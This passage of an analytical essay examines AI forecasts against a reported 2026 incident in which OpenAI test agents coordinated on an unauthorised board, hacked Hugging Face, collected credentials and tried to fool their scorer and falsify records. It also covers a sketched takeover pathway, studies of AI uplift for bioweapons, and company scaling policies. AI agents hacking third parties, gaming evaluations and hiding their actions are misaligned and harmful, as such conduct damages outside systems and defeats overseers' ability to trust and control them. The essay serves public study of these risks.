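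OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. The report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some others agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

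The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, though people first thought they were stealing the answers to the test. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce any flag they needed. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each flag, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by trying to fool it. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

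OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI found that its agents were responsible on 20 July. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) describes the signs it had missed. A team had seen an agent using a message board in May, and after a security alert on 27 June, staff decided the test could continue.

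Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour online, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

### The 2023 questions, clause by clause

Three of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions relate to these events: the METR question, which was the best crux of 2023; a question about an AI system being shut down for seeking power; and a question about whether AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

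| Question | Clause | What had happened by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | METR or a similar group reaches the finding | METR investigated what the agents did and why, not whether they had all three abilities | Unmet |
| METR | It concerns leading AI models | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model of similar scale | Met |
| METR | They can replicate themselves | Agents passed notes and roles on to later agents | Unmet |
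| METR | They acquire resources effectively | Agents gained passwords and control of servers | Largely met |
| METR | They evade deactivation in the wild | Agents went unnoticed for days, but OpenAI could stop them | Unclear |
| Power-seeking | An AI seeks power | Agents sought access far beyond their tasks | Unclear |
| Power-seeking | It is shut down for this | OpenAI deactivated the main model | Unclear |
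| Mathematics | AI solves one of the listed problems | An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Met |

Replication is the clearest gap between the predictions and the events. The agent that coordinated much of the work had taken over from the one that founded the message board, but this did not involve copying a model onto machines that its developer does not control. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, treats a hidden and lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company as the next step. She thinks leading agents will probably be capable of it within six months, so she evidently did not think they had managed it in July.

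The clause about resources is easier to judge. Sabin reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A strict reader might still require that the agents gain money or computing power they could keep.

A judge would have to decide what "deactivation" covers. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July while repairing an outage, and agents had set up another by the 8th. This restored their means of communication, but no agent is known to have survived an attempt to switch it off. The agents' attempts at concealment targeted the scorer, although the methods they researched would also have affected the records that people read.

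The question about power-seeking depends on motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The concerned side's theory never required an interest in power, so it can apply even if, as a sceptic could fairly say, an agent that collects passwords to pass an exam is cheating and has no such interest. Rosenberg and colleagues define "instrumental convergence" as the hypothesis that intelligent agents will tend to develop similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever their ultimate goals are. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That behaviour fits the theory well, even though the ultimate goal was only a test score.

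The answer to the mathematics question is clearly yes, but both groups had said in 2023 that such a proof would barely change their views. A sceptic from that study who is unpersuaded by the Navier–Stokes proof is therefore being consistent with what they said then.

### Who could rule on the METR question

Under the terms of the METR question, METR or a similar project gives the verdict, but it can judge only what a company lets it examine. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how little OpenAI let the three investigators examine. They had six days on its premises. OpenAI set the period they could study, which left out the weeks when the behaviour began and the later break-in to its own systems. It did not give them the unreleased model, which ran 95% of the agents. They had so much material that they relied on AI to analyse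 it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

In 2023, one sceptic suspected that safety organisations would have an incentive to announce that the criteria had been met. METR describes the opposite pressure. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They say this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use, and could remove non-public information from the report.

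METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such access, the lack of a finding by the end of 2030 could mean either that the models lacked the abilities or that no company had let anyone check. Concerned participants had said that a "no" would reassure them a little. They now have a good reason to qualify that promise, and their objection will be more convincing if they raise it before 2030.

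### What a half-met threshold is worth

Someone who reads the 2023 terms strictly doesn't have to update their view yet. But a conditional forecast also implies something about events that make its condition more likely without meeting it.

A person with the median sceptic's answers puts the chance of a METR finding by 2030 at 1% and the risk of catastrophe after a finding at 1%. For their overall risk estimate to be 0.10%, they must put the risk without a finding at about 0.09%. If the events of July persuaded them that the chance of a finding is now 20%, their overall estimate should rise to 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.09%, or about 0.27%, nearly three times what it was. The median concerned participant put the risk at 25% after a finding and 22.78% without one, so raising the chance of a finding from 25% to 60% would add less than one percentage point to their overall estimate.

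This assumes the incident matters only because it makes a finding more likely, and 20% is only an example. It still suggests which camp had more to learn.

### How sceptics explained the incident

Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, who thought the company's first statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first". He may have been right about the tone, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, argued that a company was unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training. He promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed the pause for other reasons. His promise set a small evidence threshold and a consequence, but didn't name anyone to judge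 whether the threshold had been met.

Others accepted the facts but disputed their importance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists their reasons, including that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and might have built the test environment badly. These objections concern auxiliary assumptions, and one of them predates the incident. Blake, one of the 2023 sceptics, had said that the METR question was partly about whether testers could pressure a model into dangerous behaviour under artificial conditions. That objection applies only in part, because OpenAI asked its agents to hack but did not ask them to leave the test, and Hugging Face's servers were real.

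A third response, easy to make after the fact, was that none of this was surprising, because models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. The median sceptic's 1% forecast was for a stronger finding than what happened in July, so it doesn't prove that sceptics were surprised, but it hardly suggests that they expected something similar.

By Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen concluded that rogue AI was perhaps less dangerous than people feared, because the first AI to go rogue had done little harm. Alexander compared this to a town that has been warned of a hurricane and takes comfort when the first cloud brings only light rain. He was right that evidence that a danger exists should usually outweigh one mild instance of it. But Cowen's argument has some force against one version of the worry about AI, that a dangerous AI would behave well until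 it could win outright. On that view, a noisy and fairly careless attack by hundreds of agents is a little surprising.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treated the incident as the first publicly known attack that AI agents had designed and carried out by themselves, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

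### Pinker and Alexander in October

The capability predictions that Alexander held against Pinker in October were mostly wrong, as the introduction described. The letters also show whether Pinker had changed his argument.

In the passage Alexander quotes, the first of Pinker's four arguments is that people who fear AI mistake intelligence for a quantity of power that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his case depends only on the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that abilities tend to rise together in rats and primates as well as in people, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for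 that to happen just below the human level.

Pinker had not changed his argument after the fact. He says he made the same one in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But the argument rules out very little, because it is only that every system will be bad at something. When GPT-4 added the trophies correctly, Pinker's guess was proved wrong, but he kept the theory. Alexander had predicted in the same discussion that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would overcome such failures, and they did. The dated record supports Alexander on capabilities, though his claim that progress will level off at some unknown level would also be hard to refute.

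The July incident counts partly against both of them. The agents learned by experiment, as Pinker says any system must, but they ran hundreds of experiments within days. They also misunderstood the exam and spent most of their effort on defeating a check that did not exist. A nearly omniscient superintelligence would not have made that mistake, but the mistake did not make Hugging Face any safer from their attack.

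Alexander admitted that he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's old statements to him on stage and watching him "squirm". Pinker had made those statements in interviews and discussions, and had never agreed to treat them as tests of his view. People who expect to be treated this way have good reason to keep their next prediction vague.

### Concerned writers who said they had expected it

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI, thought METR's findings fitted the predictions almost too well. He wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". Alexander called the incident "the world's most predictable thing" and found it hard to imagine the outlook of anyone who had changed their views because of it.

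The median concerned participant gave a METR finding a 25% chance, which was far closer than the sceptics' 1% but still meant they thought it unlikely. Cotra, who was better informed than almost anyone outside OpenAI, lists five things she had wrong when she began to investigate: the scale of the incident, the amount of communication, the agents' aims, their willingness to help each other, and the effort they put into altering records. Concerned writers had predicted that capable agents would pursue their goals by unwanted means, but they had generally not predicted that 1,200 agents would organise a research programme to deceive an exam marker in the summer of 2026.

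In September, on the first anniversary of their book about AI and extinction, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). They described agents that had escaped in May, hacked companies in July and accepted sacrifices for the group. They also complained that OpenAI had told the public late and incompletely.

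In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In August 2025 Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in *The Problem* that they expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

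The authors did not contradict any of this in September 2026. But someone who was almost certain of disaster in 2022 could not have become much more worried after the summer's events. Reassuring events could have changed their estimates more. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including several chief scientists, signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, which is at least weak evidence against the claim that humanity would not try very hard. By Alexander's account, Soares judged it too little, too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", raised his estimate of humanity's chances by a few percentage points.

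Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in October Soares put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. This is consistent with the 2025 text. If the odds were exactly even, survival until late 2036 would be half as probable on his view as on the view of someone who is sure that humanity will survive. Survival would then give a likelihood ratio of 2 against him, or one bit, the unit used in Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano. That would be modest evidence against such a dramatic forecast, and it would take ten years to obtain.

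### Whether the warnings were about knowledge or motives

People who warn of AI danger have also been accused of shifting the goalposts. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who bet against Caplan, argued that language models had already dealt with a problem that earlier writers had presented as a serious obstacle, the difficulty of specifying human values for a machine. Soares, for instance, had used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods a workshop while filling a cauldron, to show how much a simple instruction leaves out. But GPT-4 could tell a full cauldron from a flooded workshop, and could judge ordinary moral questions about as well as most people.

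Barnett argued that a usable description of human values, which programmers could question and train against, had come earlier and more easily than these writers had led people to expect. He thought this should have made them less worried, but that they had instead moved on to other difficulties. He did not accuse anyone of predicting that AI would never understand human values.

Yudkowsky and others replied that the warnings had been about what an AI would want, not what it would know. They argued that a superintelligence would need to understand people very well to outwit them, so it was unsurprising that AI understood human values. A 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", supported their account of the warnings.

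Both sides can quote the early writings because they discussed both how to specify the right goal and how to make a system adopt it. The reply defends the second problem as a continuing concern, but it doesn't show that the first was never a reason for concern. Suppose someone in 2013 gave humanity a 50% chance of solving the first problem and, if it did, a 10% chance of solving the second, with both needed for survival. Their estimate of humanity's chance of survival would have been 5%. Once the first problem was solved, that estimate should have doubled to 10%, but the chance of doom would have fallen only from 95% to 90%. Barnett could therefore be right that this person should have updated their estimate, even if they could honestly say they were still terrified.

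The July transcripts are more directly relevant to this dispute than the mathematics is. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI quotes one agent that called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. These agents evidently knew what was wanted of them, as expected if the reply to Barnett is right. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, so the failure lay in what training had reinforced. This evidence does not refute Barnett's narrower claim. The agents expected a model to read their transcripts and recognise a dishonest solution, and a model that can do that is close to the kind of judge he had in mind.

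In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites it. They have a stake in the question because they run Mechanize, a company that some of their critics say will destroy the world. Bensinger and colleagues had already published five numbered claims three months earlier, although these do not bind anyone else in the community. Three of the five concern the goals of superintelligent systems, which do not exist yet, so no behaviour by today's agents could strictly refute them.

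The accusation is therefore partly fair. Writers who count the July attack as support for these claims must accept that a year of well-behaved agents would have been evidence against the claims. The concerned participants of 2023 accepted this in writing. They promised only a small update after a "no", but even that made their view testable.

### People who said they had changed their minds

Cotra was concerned before July and became more so. She wrote that, compared with the cheating documented six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, a fraction nobody can check. Readers asked how a takeover would happen, and within days she explained that agents would first hide a deployment inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, until the company had handed them most of its work. Her six-month forecast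 about the first step is more useful because it has a date, but it concerns what agents could do, which outsiders may not be able to determine.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander was puzzled, since Altman had read the arguments years ago and should have expected something like it. Under Carlsmith's rule, if Altman thought such an incident was likely and could have foreseen that it would alarm him, he should have been more alarmed already. The same applies to everyone who had read the arguments but felt little alarm until July.

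Kokotajlo had also publicly moved his timeline later, as sceptics would have wanted. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in "AI 2027". He moved his forecasts to the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and to about 2034 for superintelligence. Because he had published his earlier dates, anyone could see how far he had moved, and critics could quote those dates against him.

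The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, shortened his timeline. In November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

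Patel's change of mind was about when powerful AI will arrive, whereas the 2023 participants were estimating the chance of catastrophe.

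## Forecasts and trials on AI help with biological weapons

Biologists and forecasters have tried to estimate how a particular AI ability would change the chance of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The worry is that AI could give someone with little training help that used to require an expert. Researchers call this help "uplift" when it goes beyond what the person could have got from the internet alone.

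### A test score as a threshold

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

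The test consists of 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The study set a higher threshold for AI, matching the best of five teams, and the median respondent did not expect AI to reach it until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so, scoring 43.8% on the whole test. According to SecureBio, AI models had begun to outperform human virologists in February 2024, so the respondents had also underestimated what AI could already do when they were surveyed.

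The threshold was unusually clear because it specified both a test and a standard, and AI met it about a year before the date in the scenario. Anyone who had given the median answers should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, about a fivefold increase in the odds. The two answers were also coherent, since people who expected a pass only after 2030 presumably gave it less than a 20% chance, the most that Carlsmith's rule allows for a fivefold rise.

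The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would. The closest evidence comes from a different panel, which the institute surveyed later in 2025 about the laboratory trial described below. That panel's median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same figure the first group had given before anyone knew that AI had reached the threshold. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people, and this broader definition should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

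Different people answered the two surveys, so this doesn't prove that anyone went back on a forecast. Members of the second panel may not have known about the test result or thought it important. They could also have pointed to safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert in the first study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some companies had introduced safeguards by the time of the second survey, but the 0.4% estimate also assumed the screening law.

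A high score on a virology test is worrying because it might mean that AI can help people in a laboratory. Yet the median expert put the risk slightly higher if AI achieved such a score (1.5%) than if half of non-experts actually made influenza with AI's help (1.25%). Medians from different questions need not be exactly consistent, but many respondents may have read each scenario as "AI has become good at biology" and raised the risk four- or fivefold regardless of the details.

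### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Using the test score as a warning assumes that a model which answers virologists' questions well can also help a beginner with laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

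An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and neither group could ask other people for help online.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the virus in the trial was one that can't reproduce by itself. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial, the team had registered its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The success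 rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

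Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The AI group usually did better on smaller measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. After seeing how few people had finished, the team also built a model that pooled all five tasks. The model's estimate was that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

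Because the team had registered its main measure, a concerned reader can't treat the result on growing cells as the main finding. But the trial had only nine successes, so its main result isn't very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If AI really had doubled the odds, the trial would therefore have found no significant difference about 64% of the time, compared with about 95% if AI made no difference. That makes this finding only about 1.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, and about 3.5 times as probable as if it tripled them. The trial gives reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made a very large difference to novices, but much less reason to think they made none.

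### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the second figure in each row divided by the first.

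| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most people expected far too many successes. At a rate of 27%, 21 members of the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups of forecasters were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant.

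The virologists do better on how much AI adds. They greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed with a search engine, but expected AI to raise that success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. These ratios are crude, since they come from dividing one median forecast by another, and the trial can't rule out either. Still, someone can badly misjudge how hard the work is and be right about how much AI helps, and the two errors have different implications. If beginners are much worse at laboratory work than experts thought, the danger from them is lower whichever model they use.

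Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate.

The forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success rate fivefold, but they had reasons to lower their outbreak forecast by only a third. The trial tested models from 2025, while the forecast was about 2028. The forecast also covered outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about either. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters lowered their estimates of an outbreak much less than their estimates of whether novices could complete the full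 procedure for making a virus. Kahneman likewise updated much more on the crux of the priming dispute than on the larger question.

Active Site wanted the forecasters to say beforehand how various results would change their view of the risk, so this case comes closer than most to a proper record of advance commitments. However, Parry and colleagues report group medians and do not compare each person's predicted change with their actual change. They also found that the risk forecasts converged on a much narrower range in the second survey. By then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the evidence.

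### Large gains at a computer

In February 2026, the same month as the laboratory trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, whose results seemed to conflict with the trial's. Novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

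Ten people in the study, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

The comparison with experts somewhat overstates the novices' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter's critique of the study, gives the underlying accuracy as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong even with AI's help. (The ratio of those two figures is 3.4, so the published figure must come from a different way of averaging.) But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people more skilled at using AI might have gained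 more.

Both teams used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in their results is more likely due to the kind of work involved than to better models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites both results, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The participants in Active Site's trial would probably agree, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People can learn how healthy cells look, or how to keep a sample clean, more easily from a video than from text.

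A sceptic can therefore cite a randomised trial in a real laboratory in which AI made no difference to the main outcome, while someone who is concerned can cite a fourfold gain on problems that used to require a trained scientist. Both can also cite the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans observe in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some readers took it as confirmation that biology depends on hands-on skill, while others concluded that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) considers the two studies together and calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to assess the risk empirically, but that doesn't establish which study should count for more.

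The forecasters of 2025 had written down thresholds of both kinds. One was the virology test, and another was whether 10% or 50% of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help. AI met the first, but nobody has shown that it met the second, and the 5.2% in Active Site's trial, on simplified tasks with an easier virus, suggests that mid-2025 models were well short of it. The published forecasts give no figure for the combination that seems to have occurred, in which AI passes the test but beginners still fail in the laboratory. The scientists in charge of Viking had the same difficulty when two of their instruments disagreed.

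The missing figure matters because two respondents can give the same forecast for different reasons. Suppose one thought that, if AI passed the virology test, there was a two-in-three chance that it would also be of real help to novices in a laboratory. If they put the risk of an epidemic at 2.1% with that help and 0.3% without it, their forecast for a pass would be ⅔ × 2.1% + ⅓ × 0.3% = 1.5%. If they later became convinced that AI did not give novices this help, they could return to 0.3% without contradicting their original forecast. Another respondent might also say 1.5%, but because they were mainly worried about trained biologists, for whom the test score mattered more than any trial of beginners. That person should stay at 1.5%. An outsider who saw only their identical written thresholds could not tell which respondent was justified in lowering their forecast.

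The second panel can't fully explain its 0.3% estimate this way. It made the estimate before learning the trial's results, when its median member still expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate.

### Whether the trial was already out of date

The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in an essay for METR (2026) that four new leading models appeared during the trial. Participants could use new releases from the three companies as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to help much. Critics can reasonably object that the trial didn't measure what AI can do for a novice now.

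In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND strengthened this objection by reanalysing the records of the task in which participants assembled DNA. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials, which needed only a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct ones, and only 12 of these went on to succeed, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%).

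The participants had often followed bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and answered poorly written questions less well. They therefore expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. They admit that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical part anyway, and the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest. SecureBio has a position in this argument, since Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had argued on its behalf in October, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. But the notebooks are good evidence that part of what looked like a lack of skill was a lack of good advice, and newer models give better advice.

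Hong and colleagues anticipated the objection that their trial is outdated. Their title dates the models to mid-2025, and they warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A concerned reader who raises the objection is therefore not inventing a new standard after an unwelcome result. The objection would have been weaker if the trial had found that AI greatly helped novices, because nobody would expect better models to help them less unless safeguards got in the way. A finding of danger stays relevant for longer than a finding of safety, so a threshold that lets people relax after a reassuring trial ought to include an expiry date.

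Righetti replies that such trials are still worth running, as long as researchers repeat them. The essay for METR proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, but later ones should be faster, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The result also established how well beginners do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline doesn't change when a company releases a model, so people will have something to compare with if a later trial finds, say, a 15-point advantage for AI. Because forecasters had put their predictions on record, everyone could see that most of them had been too worried about what AI would do in this setting.

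The argument about the baseline is the strongest part of the reply, though the baseline may be harder to measure in later trials. METR's study of programmers broke down because volunteers would not risk working without AI. Active Site kept its internet group away from AI for eight weeks, and only four of its 76 members admitted to occasional use, but that was in 2025. Repeated trials also leave a gap of months in which a more capable model might already be in use. Righetti accepts this gap only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model's weights. Repeating the same trial also wouldn't show whether AI helps teams of experts, which Righetti considers harder to study but equally necessary.

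Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, and forecasters have already predicted the results. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025 and still put the risk at 0.3%. A repeat in which a quarter of the novices succeeded would show which of the two estimates the forecasters meant.

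## Company promises tied to dangerous capabilities

Some AI companies have promised to act if they find that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a virus. Such a finding could oblige a company to delay a product or stop a training run, while a forecaster would only have to revise an estimate. In these if-then commitments, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will add certain safeguards, or pause until it can. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and counts twelve company policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and OpenAI (2023) called it "a living document" from the start.

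Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its existing models came under ASL-2. More capable ones would need ASL-3, which meant stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

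In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

### The threshold for biological weapons

Anthropic's review describes the original biological threshold as capabilities "that could assist in the creation of dangerous weapons". A search engine would meet that threshold if it were read literally. In October 2024 the company narrowed it to the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new wording specified who must be helped and with what, but not how much help is significant.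 A trial like Active Site's could measure the help, but the policy did not set a success rate that would meet the threshold.

Anthropic changed what it promised to do about dangerous capabilities more than it changed the test for them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until the company had adequate safeguards.

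Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The map from capabilities to adequate safeguards is now part of the recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, which it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments".

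### Safeguards without a finding

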